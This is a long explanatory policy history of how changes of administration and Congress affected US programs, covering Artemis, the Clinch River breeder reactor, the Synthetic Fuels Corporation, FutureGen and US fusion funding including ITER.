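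In 2019, Vice President Mike Pence moved the target for the Moon landing from 2028 to 2024, and NASA named the program Artemis. Biden kept it after taking office in 2021, although the 2024 date soon slipped. Artemis was the first goal for astronauts beyond Earth orbit to survive a change of party in the White House since Apollo. It had advantages that Constellation lacked in 2009. SLS and Orion were nearly ready for a first uncrewed flight, which took place in November 2022. European governments were supplying part of every Orion, and both parties worried about China's plans to land astronauts. These advantages probably mattered more than any legal protection, since Biden could have proposed another destination, as Obama did.

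### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has changed the program more than Biden's did. Its first full budget request, in 2025, proposed a 24 percent cut for NASA and the cancellation of 19 of its 36 major projects, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). The request would also have retired SLS and Orion after the third Artemis flight and ended Gateway, a small space station planned for lunar orbit. Congress rejected most of these proposals. A budget law passed in July 2025 provided $2.6 billion for Gateway and $4.1 billion for the SLS rockets to be used on the fourth and fifth flights, and the regular appropriation for 2026 kept NASA's funding roughly level.

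The administration could cut staff more easily. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of its civil service workforce, after it offered them incentives to resign or retire. Of its 36 major projects, 25 reported effects from the losses. In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator two months earlier, announced that the agency would start hiring again.

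Later that month Isaacman redesigned Artemis. NASA (2026) announced that Artemis III would no longer land on the Moon. Its crew would instead practice docking in Earth orbit in 2027 with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin were developing. Artemis IV would make the first landing in 2028. CBS News (2026) reported that Artemis III had been expected to land that same year, so the redesign added a test flight without changing the planned year of the first landing. The Space Review judged that neither lander could have been ready for a crewed landing in 2027.

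To launch more often, NASA decided to keep SLS close to its existing form. It dropped the planned Exploration Upper Stage, an adapter to hold cargo above that stage, and Mobile Launcher 2, the tower for the larger, upgraded rocket. In March it paused Gateway in favor of a base on the Moon's surface. Columbia Gorge News reported that Isaacman said the base would cost about $20 billion over seven years but gave no total for the wider program.

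Artemis II flew in April 2026, after these announcements but before the first audits of their cost. Four astronauts traveled around the Moon and back, the first people to do so since 1972. They flew in Orion, the capsule NASA had begun under Constellation, 14 years after it was originally due to carry a crew.

### What the dropped contracts cost

*NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (NASA OIG, June 2026) examines four of the abandoned systems. The combined value of their contracts had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion.

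| System | Contractor | Work awarded | Early value | Value when work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage | Boeing | February 2017 | $962 million | almost $2 billion |
| Universal Stage Adapter | Dynetics | June 2017 | $131 million | $353 million |
| Mobile Launcher 2 | Bechtel | June 2019 | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion |
| Gateway's habitation module | Northrop Grumman | July 2019 | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

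The $5.9 billion is the value of the contracts when NASA stopped work. NASA had not necessarily spent all of it and may reuse some of the hardware. The figure excludes the rest of Gateway, including the power and propulsion module. The early value for the habitation module dates from 2021, when NASA signed a fixed-price contract for the complete module, so the table understates growth since 2019. The loss is clearer for the launch tower, because NASA removed $1.6 billion of work on it from the assets in its 2026 accounts, according to Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026).

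Some of the cost growth came from contractors' mistakes. Bechtel underestimated how complex the tower would be, and a subcontractor found corrosion throughout the Gateway module. But NASA's changing plans also raised costs. It ordered the tower while the upper stage it was needed for was still early in design. It held back work on that stage in 2018 to concentrate on the rest of the rocket, and it bought the Gateway module before settling Gateway's requirements. In its reply, NASA accepted that all four systems had serious problems and said that basic assumptions about the missions had changed since it ordered the systems.

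Finishing the systems would have cost more. NASA OIG projected $3.7 billion for the first upper stage alone, and expected the adapter in 2030 and the Gateway module in 2031. These projections extrapolate from past growth, but even if the Gateway date is several years too pessimistic, the station would have been of little use to a 2028 landing. There was a reasonable engineering case for stopping, regardless of who was president.

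All four contracts date from Trump's first term. Biden's administration continued them, and Trump's second administration stopped them, mostly within a few weeks of a new agency head's first budget season. This reversal was therefore between one president's two terms rather than between parties. The 2019 change in the landing date and Nixon's move from Moon landings to the shuttle each came within a single administration.

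The new date is also uncertain. In July 2026, GAO reported that important lander tests, including an in-space propellant transfer and an uncrewed landing, were already more than a year late. SLS also needs a replacement for the upper stage NASA dropped. In October, Isaacman said Artemis III was on track for summer 2027 and a landing for 2028, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026). NASA had still not chosen which company's lander would carry the crew, and it planned to use a simpler spacesuit for the first landing because the full version was not ready.

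### What lasted

NASA's destinations and dates changed far more than the places and companies doing the work. Lockheed Martin was building Orion for Constellation in 2009 and still builds it. Boeing was to make the upper stage of Ares I and now makes the core stage of SLS. The company that made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters also worked on Ares I, and its successor, Northrop Grumman, supplies SLS's boosters. Johnson Space Center in Texas, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida have had major roles since Apollo. The 2010 act helped preserve this arrangement by telling NASA to build on earlier work, and Congress then paid for it every year.

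A plan of Isaacman's that leaked before the 2026 changes would have moved away from SLS entirely, according to Astronomy's *NASA overhauls Artemis, adds second mission before first lunar landing*. The plan he announced in February kept the rocket and proposed to launch it more often. Yet he has blamed this kind of continuity for the slow return to the Moon. In an October speech, he promised to end programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and designs that accommodate suppliers' lobbying (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*).

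Orion supports part of that complaint. Its development has cost about $3.5 billion more than the $6.8 billion baseline, the largest overrun among NASA's current major projects. But it was also the only US capsule ready to take people around the Moon in 2026, and it would probably not have existed if Congress had accepted Obama's original proposal. By protecting the project, Congress preserved years of work that a later president needed.

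The commercial flights that Congress doubted in 2010 have also lasted. NASA was already paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft under Bush, and Obama extended the approach to crews. By September 2026, SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions to and from the space station, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Boeing's competing capsule was still not certified after three test flights. NASA now depends on the same approach for its lunar landers, whose makers were not among Constellation's main contractors.

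## Three energy demonstration programs: Clinch River, synthetic fuels and FutureGen

The value of a public energy project, unlike that of a particle collider or a Moon landing, depends partly on the price of the fuel it would replace, so the project can lose its purpose during construction. Three US programs had this problem: the Clinch River breeder reactor, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and FutureGen, a coal plant that would have stored its carbon dioxide underground. In each, the government wanted to show that a technology worked at or near commercial size, so that companies would pay for later plants themselves. Changes of president stopped, slowed or revived these programs, but none of the final cancellations came soon after a new president took office.

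### What a breeder reactor does, and why Carter opposed it

Most uranium atoms do not split easily, so an ordinary nuclear plant uses only 1 or 2 percent of the energy in its uranium. A breeder reactor converts some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which also works as reactor fuel, and makes more fuel than it consumes. According to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1979), engineers expected the government's preferred breeder design, which was cooled by liquid metal, to use 60 to 70 percent of the energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran nuclear research, expected uranium to run short and made this design its top priority for reactor development in 1967. In 1970 Congress authorized a demonstration plant near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, about a third the size of a commercial one. Electricity companies agreed to pay part of the cost.

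Plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons. A country that relied on breeders would have to extract it from used fuel and ship it between plants, and could divert some to bombs. Jimmy Carter had promised during the 1976 campaign to minimize breeder work, but early in his presidency he considered approving the energy agency's request for Clinch River. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, objected that the request would raise spending by $41 million just as the United States was asking other countries to give up plans for plutonium. He doubted that Germany, France, Brazil, Pakistan or Japan would take such a policy seriously.

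On April 7, 1977, Carter announced a new nuclear policy, under which he deferred the project indefinitely and then tried to end it. He also argued that electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected, that the country had more uranium than they had thought, and that the plant was small, costly and out of date.

GAO disagreed with much of this. It concluded that ending Clinch River would do very little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the design was not obsolete. France, Britain and the Soviet Union were already running breeders. But GAO assumed in its advice that the country wanted a strong breeder program, and admitted that it was hard to predict when utilities would need commercial breeders.

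The change of president clearly caused the change of policy, since the energy agency wanted to continue the project and Carter's main reason was one he had campaigned on. But the project was in trouble before he took office. Its estimated cost had risen from $700 million in 1970 to $1.9 billion in 1976, and its expected start had slipped from 1980 to 1983.

### Four years of stalemate

Carter could not end the project alone. In May 1977 he deferred $31.8 million that Congress had appropriated for it. Two of the reactor's supporters, Senators Howard Baker of Tennessee and Henry Jackson of Washington, asked GAO to review the deferral because they believed it was really a rescission, which would have needed Congress's approval.

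That November Carter vetoed a bill authorizing the Energy Department's civilian programs, largely because it required him to fund Clinch River. In his veto message (U.S. Senate, *Veto—S. 1811*, 1977), he said finishing the plant would cost another $1.4 billion and that he would consider using the Impoundment Control Act to stop the spending.

The veto did not end the project, because Congress can fund a program without a new authorization. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* described how Baker and Jackson obtained a GAO opinion that Carter's plan was "substantially inconsistent" with the project's original authorization. Their side concluded that only a new law could end the project, and Congress kept funding it.

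For the rest of Carter's term, the administration spent about $15 million a month on design and components while refusing to start work at the site or continue the licensing process. GAO called this "marching in place." Carter complained in the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* that the law compelled him to spend the money. By May 1979 the project had cost $674 million, and its estimated total cost had reached $2.6 billion.

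### Reagan's revival and the Senate's refusal

Ronald Reagan wanted to build the reactor. He was cutting many other programs, but the 1981 budget bill included $228 million to begin construction, according to Time's *Clinch River*. As the new Senate majority leader, Baker could defend the project, but it still came close to cancellation several times.

| Date | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | House science committee, 22 to 18 | Rejected Reagan's request |
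| 1981 | Senate, 48 to 46 | Refused to halve the money |
| September 1982 | Senate, by one vote | Refused to end the project |
| December 14, 1982 | House, 217 to 196 | Removed all the money |
| December 16, 1982 | Senate, 49 to 48 | Restored it |
| October 26, 1983 | Senate, 56 to 40 | Refused the money to finish the plant |

The committee vote comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. Most of the other votes come from scorecards by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that opposed the reactor, including two titled *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981 and 1982). After the two votes of December 1982, negotiators agreed to pay for site preparation and engineering but not for new construction (League of Conservation Voters, 1982).

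Republicans controlled the Senate throughout these years, and some of the most effective opponents were conservatives who disliked the subsidy. *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) reported that conservative groups had joined the reactor's longtime opponents by the time bulldozers began clearing the site that September. England (1982), in *The Clinch River Folly*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that three senators unsympathetic to the project had been out of town for the September vote, so it may already have lost its majority.

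Cost was a large part of the conservative case. The estimate had reached $3.6 billion by December 1982, and GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that this left out the reactor's plutonium fuel. Congress told the Energy Department to find more private money. According to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983), the project had by then cost $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, for a total of about $4.2 billion, or six times the 1970 estimate. Inflation explains part of the increase, since consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1970 level.

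The department proposed that private sources provide $1 billion of the remaining cost, mostly through loans, and that Congress provide the other $1.5 billion in a single appropriation, which would have ended the annual votes on the reactor. James McClure, an Idaho Republican, said in the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1983) that federal wavering had already added hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost and that manufacturers had finished more than 70 percent of the equipment.

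Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, thought the single appropriation was a reason to vote no, because Congress would lose its yearly chance to review the project. He also argued that the private investors would bear no risk, because Congress would probably have to repay them if the plant's revenue fell short at any time in the next 30 years. And the utilities were offering only what they had promised a decade earlier.

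The Senate sided with Humphrey. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* described the winners as an unusual coalition of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and reported that closing the project would cost at least another $175 million. On December 1, 1983, GAO's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* confirmed that the department could now end the project because Congress had approved no money for fiscal 1984 and the contracts allowed termination when funds ran short.

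By then the president, the energy secretary and the Senate majority leader all supported the reactor, so a change of government does not explain its cancellation. The economic case had weakened. Planners in the 1960s had assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7 percent a year, but growth had fallen below 3 percent, and uranium was plentiful. Carter's election mattered mainly because it delayed construction until these changes were obvious. Under the 1976 schedule, the plant would have been running by 1983, and Congress would have been less likely to abandon a finished reactor, even an uneconomic one. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, now plans to build a small conventional reactor on the site and received a construction permit in 2026.

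### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Carter was willing to subsidize other substitutes for imported oil. In 1979, after the Iranian Revolution pushed up oil prices, he proposed an $88 billion corporation to support synthetic fuels, which are oil and gas made from coal, oil shale, tar sands or peat. He wanted the equivalent of 2.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1990, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. The Energy Security Act, which he signed on June 30, 1980, set goals of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress gave the new US Synthetic Fuels Corporation $15 billion in a single appropriation. Rothberg (1983), in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, called the wider federal and industrial effort the largest ever to increase production of these fuels.

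Congress gave the corporation more independence than an ordinary agency. The president appointed its seven directors, with the Senate's consent, for terms of up to seven years, and the corporation did not have to ask for money every year. It supported private plants mainly by guaranteeing their loans or the price of their fuel. If it guaranteed a company $60 a barrel and the market price was $35, it would owe the company $25 on every barrel. If the market price fell to $25, it would owe $35. The program therefore became more expensive as oil became cheaper, when the country needed it least.

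The president still chose the corporation's directors. Reagan had little enthusiasm for energy subsidies, and his appointees took over in 1981. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Synthetic Fuels* (1982) noted that by 1982 the new management had expressed serious reservations about the corporation's task, oil prices were falling and large companies were losing interest. In 1984 resignations left the board without a quorum for months, so it could not approve any awards until Reagan filled enough seats. Four years after the Act, the corporation had financed only two projects.

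Advance funding did not save the corporation either, because Congress could take back any money not yet committed. The slow start had left a large balance at a time of high deficits. In December 1985 House and Senate negotiators agreed to cut off the remaining money, about $7 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Votes to Cut Off $7 Billion Out of Fear of Spending Binge*. They worried that the corporation would rush to spend the money before closing, so they allowed the board only 60 more days, under tight restrictions, and gave the corporation 120 days to close.

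The corporation's signed contracts had much better legal protection than the corporation itself. According to the U.S. Code, the law barred new awards from April 7, 1986, but left existing contracts in force. The Treasury took them over. Congress also moved $400 million to an Energy Department program on cleaner ways to burn coal, according to Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels*.

Oil prices probably did more than Reagan's election to end the program. In a paper for the Heritage Foundation, Copulos (1985) argued that lower prices had made companies unlikely to invest the huge sums that synthetic fuel plants required. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* also cites a sudden drop in the oil price. However, the steepest fall came in early 1986, after the negotiators had voted, so the slower decline since 1981 is a better explanation. The election affected how much the corporation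 did before the program ended. A more willing board would probably have signed more contracts, and those would have survived, but taxpayers might have been supporting more plants that lost money.

Five energy companies built the Great Plains plant in North Dakota to turn coal into gas. Its daily output was equivalent to about 23,000 barrels of oil, less than 5 percent of the 1987 production goal. Its main federal support came from Reagan's Energy Department, which guaranteed up to $2.02 billion of its debt in 1982, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Synthetic Fuels* (1984). The owners also asked the Synthetic Fuels Corporation for price guarantees. In August 1985 they pulled out and defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1986).

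The technology worked, but the gas cost too much to produce, and the plant could not repay its debt. The government took over the plant and in 1988 sold it to Basin Electric, a local electricity cooperative, for a small fraction of its cost. Basin Electric kept it running, and since 2000 the plant has also sold carbon dioxide to oil producers in Canada, who pump it underground to force out more oil.

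### FutureGen and the cost comparison

George W. Bush announced FutureGen on February 27, 2003, as a coal power plant that would store nearly all its carbon dioxide underground. An ordinary coal plant burns powdered coal in air, and separating the carbon dioxide from the other exhaust gases takes a lot of energy. FutureGen would instead turn the coal into a mixture of gases, remove the carbon dioxide while the mixture was still under high pressure, and burn the rest to generate electricity. Operators would then compress the carbon dioxide and inject it into deep rock. The plant was designed to capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and store at least a million metric tons a year. No power plant had done this at commercial scale.

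A group of coal and electricity companies formed the nonprofit FutureGen Industrial Alliance in 2005 and agreed to pay 26 percent of the cost. According to GAO's *Clean Coal* (2009), the plant was due to begin operating in 2012. In December 2007 the alliance chose Mattoon, Illinois, from four finalists in Illinois and Texas. The Energy Department had asked the alliance not to announce a site until the department issued its environmental decision. On January 30, 2008, the department withdrew from the partnership.

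GAO's account points more to a dispute about money than to the administration punishing the choice of Illinois, although the timing might suggest punishment because Bush was a former governor of Texas. Senior officials had begun to worry about costs by mid-2007 and started renegotiating the department's share in October, two months before the alliance announced the site. They also said they had lost confidence that the alliance could pay its part. The early announcement annoyed the department and may have made a settlement harder.

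The energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, justified the withdrawal by saying that the estimated cost had nearly doubled, from $950 million to $1.8 billion. GAO found that the two figures were not comparable. The department had calculated the lower one in 2004 dollars, without future inflation, while the alliance's figure included inflation through 2017. Without that inflation, the alliance's estimate was about $1.32 billion:

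(1.32 − 0.95) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.39

So the real increase was about 39 percent. This was still a serious overrun before construction had begun, and the department had reason to fear further increases. But it had no written analysis of future costs, and it decided about six months before the alliance was due to deliver the first estimate for a specific site and technology. The department's own fossil energy office had examined 13 smaller changes to the project and thought several worth considering, each saving $30 million to $55 million. Those savings were modest beside the $370 million increase, but the office had not recommended cancellation.

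The department instead offered to help pay for carbon capture at several commercial plants, with industry covering at least half the cost. It received only a few applications, and some were for projects outside the program's scope. The same administration had launched FutureGen, approved the alliance's $1.8 billion estimate in March 2007 and then cited that estimate as grounds for withdrawing.

### FutureGen 2.0 and the spending deadline

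Barack Obama's election helped bring FutureGen back. In his first month in office he signed the Recovery Act, a stimulus law that provided $3.4 billion for carbon capture and storage. By that summer the Department of Energy had reached a provisional agreement with the alliance and expected to contribute $1.073 billion. It may also have helped that Obama had been a senator from Illinois and that the state's other senator, Dick Durbin, was one of the project's strongest supporters.

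In August 2010, however, the department replaced the new plant planned for Mattoon with a cheaper project, FutureGen 2.0. It would refit an old power plant at Meredosia, also in Illinois, to burn coal in oxygen mixed with recycled carbon dioxide. The exhaust would then be mostly carbon dioxide and water vapor, which are easy to separate. The department kept the alliance and the goal of underground storage but dropped the original design. The Department of Energy (2010) formally committed $1 billion that September.

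The alliance had to commit the money by July 1, 2015, and spend it by September 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOE Suspends $1 Billion in FutureGen Funds, Killing Carbon Capture Demonstration Project* (2015). Stimulus money is supposed to enter the economy quickly, but FutureGen 2.0 needed permits, customers and lenders before it could spend much. The Congressional Research Service's *The FutureGen Carbon Capture and Sequestration Project* describes a series of delays and a rise in the estimated cost from $1.3 billion to $1.65 billion. In late 2011 Ameren, which owned the Meredosia plant, decided to close it and left the project, so the alliance had to take over Ameren's part and redesign it. State regulators did not approve a plan for selling the electricity until December 2012.

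By October 2013 the alliance had spent only about $74 million of the stimulus money. Even if construction began the following March, it would have to spend the remaining $921 million in 19 months:

921 ÷ 19 ≈ 48 million dollars a month

Construction could not begin quickly enough because the legal and financial problems made each other worse. Rival electricity suppliers challenged the sales plan in court, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the plant's air permit. The alliance's chief executive, Ken Humphreys, said the Sierra Club's case worried investors and that major construction spending had to wait until it was over. The Environmental Protection Agency did not issue the permit to inject carbon dioxide, the first of its kind, until September 2014, a year before the deadline. According to Scientific American's *Clean Coal Power Plant Killed, Again*, the alliance still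 needed more than $600 million from nonfederal sources.

The department suspended the project in February 2015. An official said this was because the alliance would not complete its private financing in time, according to ENR's *Dept. of Energy Suspends Work on FutureGen 2.0*. Humphreys asked the department to look for a way around the deadline, without success. The alliance had spent about $200 million of its stimulus award, and the other $795 million went unused.

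The deadline was the immediate cause, but other projects met it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recovery Act Funding for DOE Carbon Capture and Sequestration (CCS) Projects* reports that Petra Nova, a carbon capture project at a Texas coal plant, spent its whole $163 million award in time and had completed more than 60 percent of its engineering, purchasing and construction by September 2015. About 43 percent of the stimulus program's money for carbon capture went unspent, or about 26 percent excluding FutureGen. The larger demonstrations tended to have the most trouble.

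FutureGen had a weaker business case than many other carbon capture projects, which planned to sell their carbon dioxide to oil producers. FutureGen intended to bury its carbon dioxide, which would bring in no revenue and required a new type of permit. Congress had not put a price on carbon emissions, so companies had little reason to pay for storage. Cheap natural gas had also made new coal plants less attractive. An extension would have given the alliance time to resolve the lawsuits, but the alliance would still have had to persuade lenders to finance an expensive coal plant.

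The 2009 appropriation protected FutureGen from annual votes for more than five years. Clinch River's supporters had wanted that protection in 1983, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had it until Congress took the money back. Congress didn't need another vote to end FutureGen, because it had set a time limit on spending the money before anyone had designed the Meredosia project. When the time ran out, the administration that had revived FutureGen had to close it.

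## US fusion research and the ITER reactor

The US government has funded fusion research continuously since 1951, although a working power plant is still years away. Congress and successive presidents have changed the program's purpose, budget and role in ITER, an international test reactor in southern France. The United States helped start ITER, left it in 1998 and rejoined in 2003.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. ITER is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. The best tokamaks of the 1990s produced only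 about 60 percent as much fusion power as it took to heat the plasma. ITER is designed to create a plasma that the fusion reactions help keep hot, and to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds. It will not generate electricity, which is a task for later plants.

### A timetable without money

The energy crisis of the 1970s made fusion a priority, and its annual budget rose from $40 million in 1973 to $355 million in 1980. On October 7, 1980, Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set a target of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration power plant. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the plan as a 20-year, $20 billion effort that the government never carried out.

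The Act authorized funding, but Congress did not appropriate the money it called for. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), the Department of Energy had estimated in 1979 that meeting the 2000 date would require annual spending to peak at $700 million in 1981 dollars. The most the program received in any year after the Act was about $426 million in the same dollars, in 1982 (Rowberg 2000).

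Ronald Reagan took office three months after Carter signed the Act, but he did not cut fusion at first. His first budget raised the request for fusion from $396 million to $460 million and cut the one for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million. The administration wanted companies to pay for most energy development and the government to keep funding basic research. Congress made the first large cut, providing $43 million less than Reagan requested for fiscal 1985. Reagan then lowered his request to $390 million for 1986 and $333 million for 1987. By 1990 the budget, adjusted for inflation, was 43 percent below its 1984 level.

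Falling oil prices and a longer expected wait for fusion power explain this decline better than the change of president. In 1984 House appropriators complained that the department was describing practical fusion power as 40 to 50 years away. The Act had called for a demonstration plant within 20 years.

### From an energy program to a science program

In 1990 an advisory committee proposed a new date, 2025, for a demonstration plant. It assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The Department of Energy adopted the date, but Congress cut the budget from $372.6 million in fiscal 1995 to $244.1 million in fiscal 1996. Rowberg calls this a 40 percent reduction, but these figures, from the same report, give a smaller one:

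1 − (244.1 ÷ 372.6) ≈ 0.34

Clinton had requested $366 million, so the cut came from Congress, where Republicans had just won both houses. This fits Berry, Burden and Howell's finding that programs are more vulnerable to changes in Congress than to changes of president. But the new majority was speeding up an existing trend. Congress had been telling the department to put more weight on science since 1984, when each party controlled one chamber, and in 1988 a Democratic Congress refused to fund construction of the next large tokamak.

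The smaller budget ended plans for another new tokamak and led the department to close the largest US fusion experiment, at Princeton, in 1997. The department dropped the 2025 date and renamed the program Fusion Energy Sciences. In 1998 Congress moved the program's funding from the energy account to the science account. The White House budget office then began to judge fusion by the standards it used for high-energy physics. In 1999 its fusion examiner told a meeting of the fusion field that "scientific excellence is the critical performance measure," according to Dean.

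This reversed the program's goal but left the program in place. It also made the budget more secure for a while, because a science program does not have to deliver a power plant by a fixed date. Rowberg thought Congress would keep supporting the program as long as its budget requests did not rise much. But progress toward a power plant would eventually require larger machines, and requesting them could end that support.

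### Leaving ITER and returning

ITER began at the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan agreed to design a reactor that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Most later US decisions about ITER came well into a president's time in office.

| Date | Decision | Made by | Time since the presidency last changed hands |
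|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leave ITER | Congress | 5 years |
| January 2003 | Rejoin the negotiations | George W. Bush | 2 years |
| 2005 | Block money and membership until March 2006 | House of Representatives | 4 years |
| November 2006 | Sign the ITER agreement | Bush administration | Almost 6 years |
| December 2007 | Provide nothing for the US contribution | Congress | Almost 7 years |
| 2025 | Propose a cut and reassess ITER's role | Trump administration | Less than a year |

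By 1998 ITER's estimated cost had reached about $10 billion, and the partners had postponed the decision on whether to build it. Congress directed the Department of Energy to leave the project once the US commitment to the design phase ended that July. House appropriators questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising technology and whether the other partners could meet their commitments. The United States had not yet promised to help build the reactor.

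Europe, Japan and Russia continued without the United States and produced a smaller design. On January 30, 2003, Bush announced that the United States would rejoin. According to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003), the estimated cost had fallen to $5 billion, and the administration expected to pay about $500 million of that over eight years. Two scientific advisory committees had recommended returning, and Ray Orbach, who ran the Department of Energy's science office, had spent months pushing for it. The White House linked the decision to its plan for hydrogen-fueled cars, since fusion plants could also make hydrogen.

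The change of president probably helped, because Bush had made energy policy a priority and his 2001 energy plan endorsed fusion research. But he waited two years to rejoin ITER, until a cheaper design and scientific support were in place, and these might have persuaded another president too.

Members of Congress worried that ITER would take money from American laboratories. On the day the US announced it would rejoin the project, Representative Rush Holt, a former assistant director of the Princeton fusion laboratory, warned against diverting domestic fusion funds to it, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). By 2005 the estimated US share had doubled to $1 billion, and the Department of Energy was planning to pay for ITER mainly by cutting other fusion research.

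The House responded by voting to remove ITER's funding and bar the United States from joining before March 2006. Dawson (2005), in *Iter funding eliminated*, reports that the amendment's sponsor, Sherwood Boehlert, was a Republican who strongly supported ITER. He wanted the administration to explain where the money would come from, and said he was tired of "international science agreements that we later come to regret." Republicans held both the White House and the House, so the dispute was more between the two institutions than between parties. In August 2005, Congress authorized negotiations on an agreement.

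### What the 2006 agreement protected

The United States and six partners signed the ITER agreement on November 21, 2006. The European Union, as host, agreed to provide 5/11 of the construction contributions, according to the National Academies' *A Review of the DOE Plan for U.S. Participation in ITER*. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each agreed to provide 1/11, or about 9 percent, mostly in machine parts instead of cash. The ITER Organization was established on October 24, 2007, with the United States as a full member.

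Nine weeks later, the final law for fiscal 2008 provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER," plus $10.7 million for related research. It also barred the department from moving other fusion money to fill the gap. Bush had requested $160 million for ITER, and the first House and Senate bills had each provided his full request for fusion. AIP's *ITER* (2008) called the cut completely unexpected.

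Democrats had taken control of Congress that January, but their first bills had supported ITER, so the change of majority poorly explains the cut. *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007) attributes the wider cuts in the law to Bush's threat to veto a more expensive bill. ITER was an easy program to cut. Domestic magnetic fusion research received about $10 million more than Bush had requested, and a separate program that studies fusion with lasers, mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons, received $62 million more.

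The agreement protected US membership, but the promised contributions remained due, so the department would have to make up the missing money later. Orbach wrote to ITER's director that the United States was firmly committed to meeting its obligations, and Bush requested $214.5 million for the following year. *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, part of the U.S. Code, also authorizes the United States to take part in building and operating ITER.

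Neither the agreement nor the authorization required Congress to appropriate the money in a particular year, so the schedule and the American role in the project were unprotected. The US project office shrank to a core team, and the 2008 law left no money for American staff at the site or for the US share of common expenses.

### The cost of absence

The National Academies warned in 2008 that the missing money would reduce American influence over ITER. There is less evidence that the earlier American absence, from 1998 to 2003, did much damage. The United States had no vote during those years, while its former partners revised the design and governments began offering sites. Yet the revised design included changes that the United States had advocated, and American fusion scientists reviewed it favorably. It was also expected to cost half as much as the original, and the United States had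 paid nothing toward the redesign.

Dean says that the ITER partners were unable to start construction in the 1990s mostly for financial reasons, so they would probably have needed a cheaper reactor even if the United States had stayed. The US exit in 1998 may have added to the pressure to economize, since the remaining members had to divide the bill among fewer governments.

The US exit from ITER harmed fusion research more at home than abroad. Congress had already closed the Princeton machine and cancelled its successor, so the exit left the country with no plan to build a reactor that could test a self-heating plasma. Staying might not have produced one much sooner, because the partners did not choose a site until 2005.

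When the United States left ITER during the design phase in 1998, it gave up its influence over the project but avoided future costs. It also lost influence when it missed a payment as a member in 2008, but it still owed its share.

### The 2026 roadmap and ITER's budget

The United States has since returned to the goal of building a power plant and kept it through two changes of party in the White House. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Department of Energy's advisers recommended preparing for a pilot plant by the 2040s. Biden's administration published a strategy for commercial fusion in 2024. Trump's second administration issued a roadmap based on that strategy in October 2025 and a final version on June 9, 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) gives the new target as commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s.

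Private investment probably helps explain this continuity. Fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a majority of those surveyed expected a commercially viable plant by 2035. These companies give the program supporters it lacked in the 1990s. Democrats and Republicans also both want to stay ahead of China. In December 2022, a laser facility in California became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than the lasers delivered to the fuel, although each burst lasted less than a billionth of a second.

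As in 1980, the timetable came without a promise of money. The department said the roadmap did not commit it to specific funding levels and that meeting the dates would depend on future appropriations. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) noted that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget would cut fusion by roughly $40 million. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) put the cut at $50 million, from $805 million to $755 million. The difference is probably the $10 million the administration requested separately for a new Office of Fusion.

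The proposed cut falls entirely on ITER. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows other fusion spending rising.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contribution to ITER | 200.0 | 170.7 | 77.5 |
| Other fusion research and facilities | 590.0 | 635.0 | 677.8 |
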